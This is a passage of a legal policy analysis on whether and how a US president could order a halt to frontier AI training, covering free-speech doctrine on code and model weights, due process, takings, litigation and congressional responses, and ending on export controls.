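- If a rule does not restrict speech, the government needs only a rational reason for it. Ordinary business regulation nearly always passes this test, called rational basis review.
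- If a rule restricts speech whatever its content, it faces intermediate scrutiny. It must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and must not burden substantially more speech than necessary.
- If a rule restricts speech because of its topic or message, it faces strict scrutiny. The government must prove that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it usually loses.

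A limit of 10^26 training operations looks neutral because it applies regardless of what the training text says. A test based on what a model can explain, such as how to make a pathogen, would measure danger better but is more likely to face strict scrutiny. Judges also apply strict scrutiny to a rule that officials adopted because they disliked a message, even if its wording is neutral, so a president who announced the limit as a way to stop "woke" AI would lose its main legal advantage.

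### Source code

The idea that the First Amendment protects computer code comes mostly from disputes over encryption in the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department, which then controlled encryption exports, refused to let him share the program or even the paper describing it.

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, recounts that when Bernstein sued, a district court held that source code is speech. A Ninth Circuit panel agreed in 1999, because cryptographers use code to explain ideas to each other much as mathematicians use equations. The panel left open whether object code, the version that computers run, is speech too. The full court withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case, but the dispute ended before it could rule. Bernstein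 was free to post his work, but the famous *Bernstein* opinion is not binding precedent.

*Junger v. Daley* (2000) is more useful to a developer because the opinion still stands. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his website. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, but said judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, the Second Circuit treated a program for unlocking DVDs as speech but still upheld a ban on distributing it, because the ban targeted what the program did.

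A ban on publishing training code would therefore probably face intermediate scrutiny, and the government might win. The sample order contains no such ban, and adding one would achieve little in 90 days, because nobody can use the code for a run above 10^26 operations without tens of thousands of chips.

### Whether model weights are speech

The sample order does forbid developers to publish new weights. Rozenshtein thinks the First Amendment generally allows this because weights are functional. People write source code partly for other people to read, but weights are billions of numbers that tell a machine what to do, and even an expert cannot read them. He borrows the legal scholar Orin Kerr's point that handing someone a padlock may be the best way to teach them how it works, but that does not make the padlock speech. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) reaches the same conclusion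 and compares weights to the object code that the Ninth Circuit left out of its *Bernstein* ruling.

*Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Paradis, 2024) takes the opposite view. Paradis considers a language model's weights to be data that represent a huge collection of speech, which the developer chose and arranged. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained on MSNBC's. He also doubts that it matters whether people can read the weights, since nobody can read the pits on a CD, yet the First Amendment protects the music.

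Paradis relies heavily on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a challenge to Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media companies could remove or demote posts. The Supreme Court returned both cases to the lower courts for more analysis, but the majority said that selecting and arranging other people's speech is itself expressive, even when a company uses algorithms to do it on a vast scale. Paradis sees no good reason to treat the selection of training data differently.

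The comparison with a CD is limited because a CD player reproduces the song that a musician recorded, while a model produces sentences that nobody chose. Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a related doubt in *Moody*, asking whether a human has made an expressive choice at all if a company lets an AI system determine which posts are hateful.

Even if Paradis is right that a model is speech, courts would not automatically apply strict scrutiny. They normally apply intermediate scrutiny to a rule that ignores content, however expressive the thing it restricts. In response, developers could cite a 1983 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on paper and ink that fell on only a few large newspapers. A computing limit would be similar in that it would affect only about five companies. The government would have to show that very large models carry special dangers, which is easier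 than showing that large newspapers do.

### Training and the TikTok ruling

Training a model is further from speech than publishing its weights, because a training run by itself communicates nothing. Developers would reply that the right to publish a model means little without the right to make one, and that the government could not, for example, get around the First Amendment by banning typing. A court might assume, without deciding, that training has some protection and ask whether the halt passes intermediate scrutiny.

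The Supreme Court took this approach in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025). Congress had barred companies from distributing or hosting TikTok in the United States, where it had 170 million users, unless its Chinese owner gave up control. The Court unanimously upheld the law because Congress wanted to stop China from collecting those users' data, a purpose unrelated to the content of their videos. The D.C. Circuit had upheld the law in 2024 even under strict scrutiny.

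Government lawyers could use much of this ruling to defend an AI halt. The justices accepted a reasonable prediction that China might exploit the data, without proof that it had done so. They also rejected the argument that the law was invalid because it left out other apps that collect similar data. A developer could expect a similar response if it complained that the sample order stops new models but leaves existing ones on sale.

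But the justices deferred to "the predictive judgments of Congress", and they might defer less to a president acting under an old, general statute. They also relied on Chinese control of TikTok, and an American developer has no foreign owner to remove. They stressed that their ruling was narrow and that a law aimed at any other speaker would need "a distinct inquiry".

Under intermediate scrutiny, developers would probably argue that the order is too broad, because a limit of 10^26 operations would stop a large weather model as well as one that might break into power stations. But the government does not have to choose the least restrictive rule, and the order still allows smaller models, research and the use of existing systems. I would be cautious about predicting a government win without any evidence of danger, but good evidence that the next generation of models could cause serious harm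 would probably be enough to justify a 90-day halt.

### Model outputs and foreign users

A ban on releasing new models would also affect the people who want to use them. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver foreign communist propaganda. The Court relied on the readers' rights, so a model's answers might have protection even if the model has no rights.

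Mark and Scher expect courts to protect text that people use a model to produce. Salib (2024) argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* that the First Amendment should not cover AI outputs, and warns that courts would otherwise apply their most demanding review to safety laws. Courts have barely begun to address whether outputs are protected. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold, at that early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, that a chatbot's output is speech.

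If outputs are protected speech, the release ban would probably face intermediate scrutiny. Users' continued access to older models would help the government's case. Rozenshtein accepts that limits on weights might violate users' rights if they stopped people from using a model, but he notes that most people use models through the cloud without needing the weights. The sample order blocks both cloud access and access to the weights for new models, so his argument helps the government less here.

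Foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, as the Supreme Court noted in the TikTok case, so they could not challenge the foreign-access version on free speech grounds. But American developers have rights when they communicate with foreigners, and so do foreigners living in the United States. A French engineer in Boston, for example, could bring a claim.

The government's purpose would matter here, as it does under IEEPA's exemption for information. A ban meant to stop foreigners from learning something would probably face strict scrutiny, a test the government can sometimes pass. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching even peaceful skills to designated terrorist groups, without requiring proof of an imminent attack. The ruling would support cutting off named hostile groups, but not foreigners in general.

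### Research and prior restraint

A prior restraint forbids speech before it happens, instead of punishing it afterwards. Judges presume that such orders are unconstitutional. In 1971 the government tried to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court ruled for the newspapers about two weeks after a judge first halted publication. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government had to show disclosure would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage".

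The government has met a test like this at least once, in 1979, when a federal judge in Wisconsin stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court decided whether the judge was right.

An order forbidding researchers to publish a better training method would be a classic prior restraint. Mark and Scher think a speculative danger, even of human extinction, would not justify one. The judge in the *Progressive* case knew what hydrogen bombs do, whereas officials would have to show that one particular AI paper would surely lead to disaster. The sample order avoids this problem by not restricting research.

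Whether the release ban is also a prior restraint depends on whether a model is speech. Mark and Scher distinguish a flat ban from a licensing system. Courts accept licensing more readily if it has clear standards, quick decisions and court review, and if the government must justify each refusal. The sample order is a flat ban. A drafter could make it legally safer by letting developers apply to release a model and requiring an answer within a fixed period, such as fourteen days.

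| Restriction | Version of the sample order | Likely test |
|---|---|---|
| Training, and cloud providers' refusal of such work | Full and domestic; foreign customers only in the foreign-access version | Rational basis, or intermediate scrutiny if training has some protection |
| Use of new models through the cloud | Full and domestic; foreigners only in the foreign-access version | Probably intermediate scrutiny |
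| Publication of new weights | All three | Rational basis if weights are purely functional; otherwise intermediate scrutiny, with a risk that judges see a prior restraint |
| Access, if the aim is to stop foreigners from learning something | Foreign-access | Strict scrutiny |
| Publication of source code | None | Probably intermediate scrutiny |
| Publication of research | None | Strict scrutiny and the rule against prior restraints |

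### What a named company is owed

Due process mostly concerns how the government makes a decision. The leading case on national security orders against a particular company is *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014). In March 2012, Ralls, an American company with two Chinese owners, bought four wind farm projects near a Navy installation in Oregon. CFIUS, the government committee that reviews foreign investments, restricted access to the sites and stopped construction, and President Barack Obama then ordered Ralls to sell the projects. Neither the committee nor the president had let the company see and answer the evidence.

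The D.C. Circuit held that this violated due process and required the government to give Ralls the unclassified evidence behind the president's order and a chance to respond (*Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investments*, 2014, via Justia). The ruling did not entitle Ralls to keep the wind farms, because the government could hear its reply and still reach the same decision. It came almost two years after Obama's order, and a similar delay would be too late to help a company facing a 90-day halt.

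Judges decide how much procedure is due by weighing the company's interest, the risk of a mistake and the burden on the government. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the August ruling on the Pentagon's blacklist, Judge Rita Lin described what a company is normally owed before the government labels it a security risk:

1. notice of the proposed action
2. the unclassified material on which officials plan to rely
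3. a chance to rebut it, at least in writing

Lin took these requirements largely from D.C. Circuit cases, including a ruling nine days earlier on Hesai, a company the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". Officials may act first if there is real urgency, for example when a suspected terrorist group could move its money before a freeze. They need a more specific reason than a general reference to national security. In September the D.C. Circuit upheld the separate Anthropic designation and found no constitutional violation, so judges differ on how to apply the rule.

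An order to stop one dangerous training run could meet the urgency test. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court allowed federal inspectors to stop dangerous mining immediately, with a hearing afterward. Mine owners could ask for temporary relief and get an answer within five days. A similar procedure would suit an AI halt and give the developer a quick way to correct technical mistakes, such as an official counting the same computation twice.

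A halt on the whole industry requires much less individual procedure than a halt on one company. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), the Supreme Court held that Colorado did not owe each property owner in Denver a hearing before raising all their valuations by 40%. When a general rule affects many people, they have to protect themselves mainly through politics. A limit of 10^26 operations is a general rule even if it affects only a few companies, because it does not depend on findings about each one. A company that denied having crossed the limit would have a better claim to a hearing, since that dispute depends on its own records.

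The Commerce Department's secret June letter went only to Anthropic and was "issued without warning", according to Harvard Law Review. Under *Ralls*, Anthropic could have asked for the unclassified evidence about the jailbreak. The government would have answered that the danger was too urgent to wait, but that argument is harder to make if officials had helped test the model before its release.

### Orders that punish criticism

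An otherwise lawful order can violate the First Amendment if officials issue it to punish speech. The company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the order would discourage an ordinary person from speaking again, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the order. If it does, the government must prove that it would have issued the order even without the speech, and Lin emphasised that proving it *could* have done so is not enough.

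Judges look for evidence of motive in the timing of an order and in what officials said about the company. A few hostile remarks may not be enough. In a 2026 case about federal unions, the Ninth Circuit found no retaliation because the order had a legitimate security basis and the hostility appeared only in accompanying talking points. Lin thought Anthropic's case was different because the hostile language was in the government's decisions.

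EFF, the digital rights group that represented Bernstein, sees the June export controls as more retaliation. *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory* connects them to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The reported lack of similar controls on comparable models supports that view, but the government lifted the controls after Anthropic improved its safeguards, which suggests that at least part of the concern was real.

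The full sample order would be easier to defend because it applies to every developer above the same threshold, whether the developer supports or criticises the president. Exemptions could undermine this defence. If officials let a friendly company finish its training run but refused the same request from a critic, the critic could challenge the refusal even if the original order was neutral.

### When a halt becomes a taking

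If the government seized a developer's chips and used them, it would have to pay. When a rule only limits how owners use their property, courts usually decide whether it is a taking that requires compensation by weighing three factors from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978): the economic impact on the owner, the interference with the owner's reasonable investment expectations, and the character of the government's action. In that case, the city had refused to let the owner of Grand Central Terminal build an office tower above the station. The Supreme Court found no taking, partly because the owner could still run the station profitably.

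The sample order's economic impact would vary a lot between companies. Google could use its chips for search, existing models and cloud customers. A start-up that had spent all its money on one unfinished model might go bankrupt, and would have a much stronger claim to compensation.

Developers invested billions when no federal law limited training, so they could argue that a halt upset their expectations. The government would answer that everyone in the industry knew regulation was possible. It could also cite *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), in which the Supreme Court suggested that owners of business property other than land should expect that new rules might make it worthless.

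The character of the action would favour the government if it stopped training to prevent harm and took nothing for itself. This was much of the reasoning in *Central Eureka*, the case about closed gold mines. If a president used the Defense Production Act to move computing time to defence work, that would strengthen the argument that the statute allows the order, but it would also make the order look more like the government taking property for its own use.

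A temporary halt is not automatically a taking, even if it stops all use of the property. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), officials had stopped nearly all building on sensitive land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while they prepared a plan. Landowners argued that a total ban always requires payment, however short. The Supreme Court disagreed, six to three, and held that courts should normally apply the *Penn Central* factors. But it also said that a moratorium of more than a year deserves special scepticism. A 90-day halt is less than a tenth as long as the one at Lake Tahoe. A president who kept renewing it would pass the one-year mark during the fifth order.

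### What 90 days might cost

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's November report on a securities filing. That gives a rough idea of the sums a developer might claim:

- The quarter had 92 days, so the company took in about $185 million a day, or $16.6 billion over 90 days.
- The sample order leaves existing models on sale, so most of that revenue would continue. If a new model would have increased sales by a fifth, the halt would cost Anthropic about $3.3 billion in revenue.
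- If the halt idled 100,000 H100-equivalents, and each rents for $2 an hour, their use for 90 days would be worth $432 million.

The rental figure is the closest of the three to what a court would award. The Constitution requires payment for the property taken, and for a temporary taking that usually means its market rent. Courts do not normally add the owner's lost sales or profits. Revenue is also a poor guide to value because it leaves out costs. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the same quarter.

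Even $432 million is probably too high, because the order does not require anyone to leave chips idle. If the owner could earn half the normal rent from permitted work, the loss would fall to $216 million. A developer that rents its chips might have no claim for a disrupted contract. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the Supreme Court refused to compensate a customer that lost a valuable contract when the government requisitioned a steel maker's entire output.

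A developer would most likely receive no compensation for a single 90-day halt, because the *Penn Central* factors mostly favour the government. A developer seeking compensation would normally sue in the Court of Federal Claims, which can award money but cannot order the president to lift the halt.

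## How courts and Congress could end, narrow or confirm a halt

A developer that wants to resume training, rather than seek compensation later, would sue in federal district court and ask a judge to stop officials from enforcing the order. Its lawyers could file within a day. But the case would have to move very fast to help during a 90-day halt, and courts have often let the government keep enforcing a disputed policy while it appeals. Congress could also end a halt, or make it lawful, by passing a statute.

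### Who can sue, and where

A plaintiff needs standing, which means an injury that the order causes and a court can remedy. A developer told to stop a training run clearly has standing, as does a cloud provider told to turn away paying customers.

A customer's injury is less direct because the order binds the developer. In *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025), the Supreme Court let fuel producers challenge emissions rules that applied to car makers, since the rules would predictably reduce fuel sales. A business that loses access to a model could make a similar argument. It would have an easier case than the social media users in *Murthy*, because the government's order would clearly have caused the loss.

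To challenge a halt, a state would need an injury of its own, because it generally cannot sue the federal government just to protect its residents. Twelve states sued over the 2025 tariffs partly because their agencies buy imported goods. California could do the same if a halt kept it from using a model it had contracted for. Lost income tax from AI companies would be a weaker basis for a suit, since the Supreme Court was sceptical of such indirect costs in *United States v. Texas* (2023).

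Plaintiffs can usually sue in Washington or where they are based. Most leading developers have offices in California and would probably prefer to file there, because the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon in September. They would sue the official enforcing the order, as the steel companies sued Charles Sawyer, because courts avoid issuing injunctions against a president personally.

### Legion's lawsuit

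When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, Anthropic did not sue, but its customer Legion LegalTech did. Legion is a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers and relies on Anthropic's models. Some of its programmers are Canadians working in Canada. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order and said it would seek a preliminary injunction, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

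MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion based its right to sue on its "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5. Legion argued that the order violated ECRA, IEEPA and the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which governs how agencies make rules and how courts review them. The IEEPA claim looks weak, because Lutnick had not relied on that statute. Legion had a stronger argument about its injury, which was that its field is so competitive that it could never regain the ground it lost while the model was unavailable.

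Anthropic was negotiating with the government at the time. Bloomberg's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* reports that the company's spokesperson, asked about the lawsuit, said it was "grateful to the administration" for trying to resolve the matter quickly. A developer that depends on officials for its next release may prefer to let a customer sue.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, and Legion then dropped the case. Its law firm confirmed this on 31 July in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The court therefore did not rule on whether the order was lawful, so the next company to receive such a letter cannot cite the case as precedent.

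Legion might have been able to continue its case. Courts normally dismiss a case as moot once the disputed order is no longer in effect, but they make an exception for actions that end too quickly for full review and are likely to affect the same plaintiff again. In 2016 the Supreme Court treated contracts lasting up to two years as too short for full review, so a 90-day order would qualify. The plaintiff would still have to show a reasonable chance of facing another order, which would be easy if the president had already renewed the halt.

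### Getting an order from a judge

A temporary restraining order is the fastest remedy. A judge can grant one within hours, but it lasts at most 14 days unless the judge extends it or the other side consents to a longer period. The judge can normally extend it only once, for no longer than the original period. A preliminary injunction can last until the case ends, but the judge must hear from the government before granting one.

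The tests are much the same. Judge Katsas (2022), in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo*, set out what a plaintiff must establish for a preliminary injunction:

1. **It will probably win the case.** A wholly American developer would have a very good argument against a halt under IEEPA, and a more doubtful one under the Defense Production Act.
2. **It will probably suffer irreparable harm without an injunction.** Lost money often does not count, because a court can award it later. A developer would answer that it could not recover its lost profits from the government, and that its competitors abroad would keep training.
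3. **The balance of hardship favours it.** The judge compares the developer's losses with the danger officials describe.
4. **An injunction serves the public interest.** When the government is the defendant, judges usually combine this with the previous question.

The Supreme Court stated this test in *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), where environmental groups sought to limit the Navy's use of sonar because it could harm whales. The Court ruled that the Navy's need for realistic training outweighed any such harm. A developer with a strong legal argument could similarly lose on the last two points if officials had credible evidence that its next model was dangerous.

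Courts disagreed about that balance in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic filed its California case on 9 March (Beck, 2026, *Anthropic Sues Defense Department Over Supply Chain Risk Designation*) and won a preliminary injunction 17 days later. The D.C. Circuit then decided the balance weighed against Anthropic for the related designation.

A judge could also narrow the sample order instead of blocking it. If the president had used IEEPA, for instance, the judge could bar officials from enforcing the order against purely American training runs but still let them stop cloud providers from serving foreign customers. A judge with free speech concerns might suspend the ban on publishing weights and leave the training limit in force.

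### Why export orders are hard to challenge

Under the APA, a court can set aside an agency's decision if it exceeds the statute or if the agency failed to explain it properly. The second ground helped the offshore wind developers. Since 2024, judges in APA cases have decided for themselves what a statute means, instead of accepting any reasonable reading by the agency.

*50 U.S.C. § 4821* (2024) exempts functions exercised under ECRA from the APA's sections on judicial review and from section 558, which bans sanctions that no law authorises. Legion's APA claim would probably have failed for this reason.

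A company can still argue that the agency acted ultra vires, meaning beyond its legal powers, but this is very hard to prove. FedEx tried after paying $500,000 to settle 53 alleged export violations. It argued that the Commerce Department could not hold it liable for helping with illegal exports it did not know about. Judge Millett (2022), writing for the D.C. Circuit in *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce*, rejected this argument. She called such a claim "essentially a Hail Mary pass", meaning a desperate attempt, and required FedEx to show that the department had plainly exceeded its powers and violated a "clear and mandatory" prohibition in the statute.

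Eleven days later the same court applied the test to Changji Esquel, the owner of a spinning mill in Xinjiang. Commerce had barred American exports to the company because it believed the mill used forced labour. Changji lost, and three parts of the ruling would help the government defend an AI order:

- ECRA lets Commerce take "any other action" necessary to carry out the statute, unless another law forbids it. Katsas read this clause broadly.
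- He doubted that an agency acts ultra vires when it breaks its own regulations. Several of the best objections to Lutnick's letter are of that type, including his use of a rule about military intelligence to justify a worldwide ban.
- He gave no weight to a pending bill that would have expressly added human rights abuses to the relevant section, even though both houses had passed versions of it. Lawyers who cite the Remote Access Security Act as proof that Commerce lacks power over remote use should expect the same answer.

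These rulings would protect the foreign-access version of the sample order much better than the domestic one. A judge could find that stopping a training run in Texas goes plainly beyond ECRA. The developer could also argue that such an order is not a function "exercised under" ECRA, which would restore ordinary APA review. FedEx made a version of this argument in a footnote, but Millett ruled that the company had forfeited it, and added that the argument merely restated the ultra vires claim. A domestic developer would have better facts, but I don't expect the argument to succeed often. Constitutional claims, such as retaliation for criticism, do not depend on the APA.

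Courts can still use the APA to review agency decisions made under IEEPA and the Defense Production Act. Export law would give a halt the most protection from judges but the least power over domestic training.

### Orders signed by the president

A drafter might try to avoid APA review by having the president set the limit personally. The Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the president is not an "agency" under the APA. In *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), it refused to review how a president had used the discretion Congress gave him to close military bases.

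Someone other than the president has to enforce the order, so the developer could still sue that official and argue that the statute does not authorise the halt. Even a judge who accepted the president's account of the threat would decide independently what the statute covers. The Supreme Court interpreted IEEPA for itself in the tariff case, even though Trump had signed the orders.

Courts defer most to predictions about danger. Millett wrote that Commerce's interpretation of its export powers also deserves "substantial deference" because the subject is so close to national security. But officials still need evidence. Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, ruling for Anthropic in August, wrote of the government's file, "The record is slim." A halt would be easier to defend if officials assembled the technical evidence before the president signed it,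 since a judge may distrust reasons that they supply afterwards.

### Who benefits from an injunction

Until 2025, a single district judge could block a federal policy for everyone in the country. The Supreme Court ended most such universal injunctions in *Trump v. CASA* (2025), a dispute over Trump's order restricting birthright citizenship. It held 6–3 that judges probably lack the power to protect people who have not sued, but may still give the plaintiffs complete relief.

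This limit matters less for an AI halt than for a citizenship rule, because only about five companies train the largest models and all can afford lawyers. If Google won an injunction, the others would have to sue quickly or remain halted while Google trained. A developer that rents chips would need an injunction that also protects its cloud provider, at least for that developer's training runs, because the provider might otherwise keep refusing the work.

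Customers would have more trouble ending a halt for everyone. If Legion had won, the judge could have ordered officials to let Anthropic serve Legion, but a bank in Toronto would have remained cut off. Customers could try to bring a class action, which *CASA* still allows if they meet the usual requirements. The justices also left open whether courts can cancel an agency's action for everyone under the APA. ECRA's exemption rules out that remedy too, so a broad export order would be especially hard to end in one case.

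### How long a weak order could last

Past orders suggest that a legally doubtful halt could survive for much or all of its 90 days.

| Order | Approximate time in force | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls on Anthropic, 2026 | 18 days | The Commerce Department lifted them |
| Offshore wind suspensions, 2025–26 | 21 to 42 days | District judges issued injunctions |
| Trump's and Hegseth's bans on Anthropic, 2026 | 27 days | A district judge issued an injunction |
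| Steel seizure, 1952 | 55 days | The Supreme Court ruled against Truman |
| National eviction moratorium, 2020–21 | 11 months | It expired, and a replacement lasted 23 days |
| IEEPA tariffs, 2025–26 | Just over a year | The Supreme Court ruled against Trump |

How soon a court ruling ends a halt depends largely on whether a higher court pauses the ruling. A district judge ruled against Truman 22 days after he seized the steel mills, but an appeals court paused that ruling and the government kept the mills for another 33 days. The Court of International Trade ruled against Trump's tariffs in May 2025. An appeals court paused the ruling the next day, and the government kept collecting the tariffs for almost nine months.

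If a court first ruled against a halt on day 30 and the case then moved as fast as the steel seizure case, the halt would end around day 63. Few cases move that fast. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the D.C. Circuit agreed on 8 April 2026 to expedite Anthropic's challenge to its designation, heard arguments on 19 May and ruled on 25 September. The ruling came 170 days after the court agreed to expedite the case, nearly twice the length of a full halt.

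A short deadline can even help the government. During the pandemic, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention banned many evictions across the country. A federal judge ruled in May 2021 that the agency had no such power, but paused her ruling while the government appealed. On 29 June the Supreme Court refused, five to four, to let the ruling take effect. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who cast the deciding vote, agreed that the ban was unlawful but voted to leave it in place because it was due to expire on 31 July. The ban ran for another 87 days after the judge ruled against it.

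The agency then issued a narrower ban, which the Court blocked on 26 August. If a president renewed an AI halt after a similar warning, the justices would probably be less patient, but the halt's first 90 days would already be over.

### Why companies may obey first

The June order gave Anthropic very little time to consider a lawsuit. Legion's complaint put the deadline at about 90 minutes, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. If Anthropic had disobeyed the order and challenged it afterwards, it would have risked criminal penalties under ECRA.

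Cloud providers have another reason to comply with export orders. Because FedEx lost its case, Commerce can impose civil penalties on a company that helps with an illegal export, even if the company did not know the export was illegal. A provider unsure whether an order covered a customer's work would probably refuse the work.

Even a developer with an injunction might hesitate to restart a training run, because the Supreme Court has never settled whether people can be penalized for what they did under an injunction that a higher court later reverses. The developer's lawyers could ask the judge to address this expressly, though the government might dispute the judge's power to do so. The developer might also decide that a month of cautious negotiation would do it less harm than a year of conflict with the officials who review its models.

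### How Congress could end a halt

If the president had used IEEPA, Congress could pass a joint resolution ending the national emergency. Congress tried this after Trump declared an emergency on 15 February 2019 to pay for a border wall. Both houses passed a resolution within a month, but Trump vetoed it, and on 26 March the House vote to override him, 248 to 181, fell well short of the required two-thirds.

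The president's allies can also prevent a vote. In March 2025, House Republicans stopped the National Emergencies Act's deadlines from running on resolutions against some of Trump's tariff emergencies by adopting a rule that the remaining days of that year's session would not count as calendar days. Even if an emergency ended, an order under ECRA or the Defense Production Act would remain in force.

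Congress could instead refuse to fund the halt by adding a clause to a spending bill that forbids officials to use any money to enforce the order. The president could veto that bill too, but would risk losing money for the rest of the government. Barack Obama repeatedly signed defence bills that barred him from moving Guantánamo detainees to the United States, although he objected to the restriction.

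A funding ban would not fully end a halt, because a halt costs so little to run. Officials could no longer inspect data centres or take developers to court, but the order would remain in force. A cautious company might keep obeying it, since a later Congress could restore the money before the time limit for prosecutions ran out. Congress could end the halt much more clearly by passing a statute that cancelled the order and any penalties under it.

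### Approving a halt afterwards

Congress can also retroactively approve an order that lacked legal authority. In *Swayne & Hoyt v. United States* (1937), the Supreme Court confirmed that Congress may ratify an executive act that it could have authorised in advance. Congress approved Franklin Roosevelt's closure of the banks in this way three days after he ordered it.

If Congress ratified an AI halt, the president's authority would fall into the strongest of Justice Jackson's three categories of presidential power, and arguments about the meaning of old statutes would mostly disappear. Developers could still bring constitutional claims. Congress also could not retroactively make it a crime to have trained a model when no valid law forbade it.

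The main problem would be getting Congress to approve a halt quickly. In 1933 Congress was ready to approve Roosevelt's bank closure at once, but an AI bill would probably need 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster. A president planning a halt should therefore have a draft bill ready and consult congressional leaders before signing the order. If Congress did nothing, as after the steel seizure, the president could not treat its silence as approval.

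### Granting the power in advance

Congress has not passed any bill that would let a president stop AI training. One of the bills closest to granting that power is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced in the Senate in September 2025. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in government testing, and forbid them to deploy a model until they complied. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. The Remote Access Security Act would strengthen export controls, but only over foreigners' remote access.

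On 10 June 2026, two days before Lutnick's letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a broader power in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He compares advanced models to aircraft, which need safety approval before they carry passengers. He wants outside experts to test large models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that makes the others worse. The government could "block or deter" the deployment of any model that poses an unacceptable risk in one of these areas.

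Anthropic (2026) published a more detailed framework with the essay. It would cover companies that train models using more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. If a company skipped the required tests, or if the tests revealed a serious danger, an agency could seek fines or a ban on deploying further models. In extreme cases, it could seek limits on models already in use.

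Under the framework, the agency might have to ask a court for any penalty or ban, and could act alone only to prevent an imminent catastrophe. An emergency order would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. Developers could also get fast court review and would have a right to equal treatment. These protections would have been useful to Anthropic in June, when it received what Rozenshtein calls a "standardless export letter". He thinks Congress should write proper standards if the government is going to switch models on and off.

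OpenAI had proposed a milder plan eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the evaluator in that plan cannot block deployment.

Opponents have good reasons to worry about a blocking power. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to protect its dominance or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. The revenue and spending thresholds partly address the first accusation by exempting small competitors. But a fast-growing rival would face the rules just as it began to threaten the established companies, which would already have testing staff and contacts at the agency.

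The risk of political abuse is a more serious objection. A president who appoints the agency's leaders could press them to delay a critic's model and approve a friend's. Requiring the agency to go to court would make this harder, though a company could still lose months to an investigation that never reached a judge.

Regulators may also lack the knowledge to judge new models. Amodei accepts that rules written too early can impose useless work and miss the real dangers, which is why Anthropic previously supported only transparency laws. He argues that the hacking ability of the company's Mythos model has changed the situation. But Anthropic concedes that there is not yet a mature system of independent evaluators, and warns that developers might choose the least demanding one. If Congress created the blocking power before such a system existed, the agency could end up relying on tests from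 the companies it was supposed to check.

The proposal would also do little to stop training, because a developer could finish a training run of any size before the agency had a model to assess. It corresponds roughly to the release ban in the sample order, with a threshold ten times lower. Amodei expects that governments may need more aggressive measures if AI starts to resemble weaponizable nuclear material, but he thinks it is too early to design them. A president who wanted to halt training would still need Congress to write a different law.

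## Reaching AI development in other countries

US law gives the government broad power over what foreign developers can buy from Americans, but the president cannot order a Chinese laboratory to stop training AI models.

The president has broader legal power over AI development abroad than at home because Congress wrote the main statutes for dealings with foreigners. Export law applies once an item leaves the country, and anything a Chinese developer owns meets IEEPA's requirement of a foreign interest. Foreign companies operating abroad have no free speech rights under the US Constitution, and ECRA exempts most Commerce Department decisions from ordinary court review. Courts are also less likely to block the controls under the major questions doctrine, since two presidents have restricted AI chip exports since 2022 and the House has voted to widen the restrictions.

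In practice the government can only slow a foreign developer down by withholding things it needs. The most important of these is computing power.

### Chips and the machines that make them

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its first broad AI chip controls on 7 October 2022. According to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), they covered advanced chips, the computers that contain them, and chipmaking equipment. BIS feared that China would use the computing power to overtake the American military.

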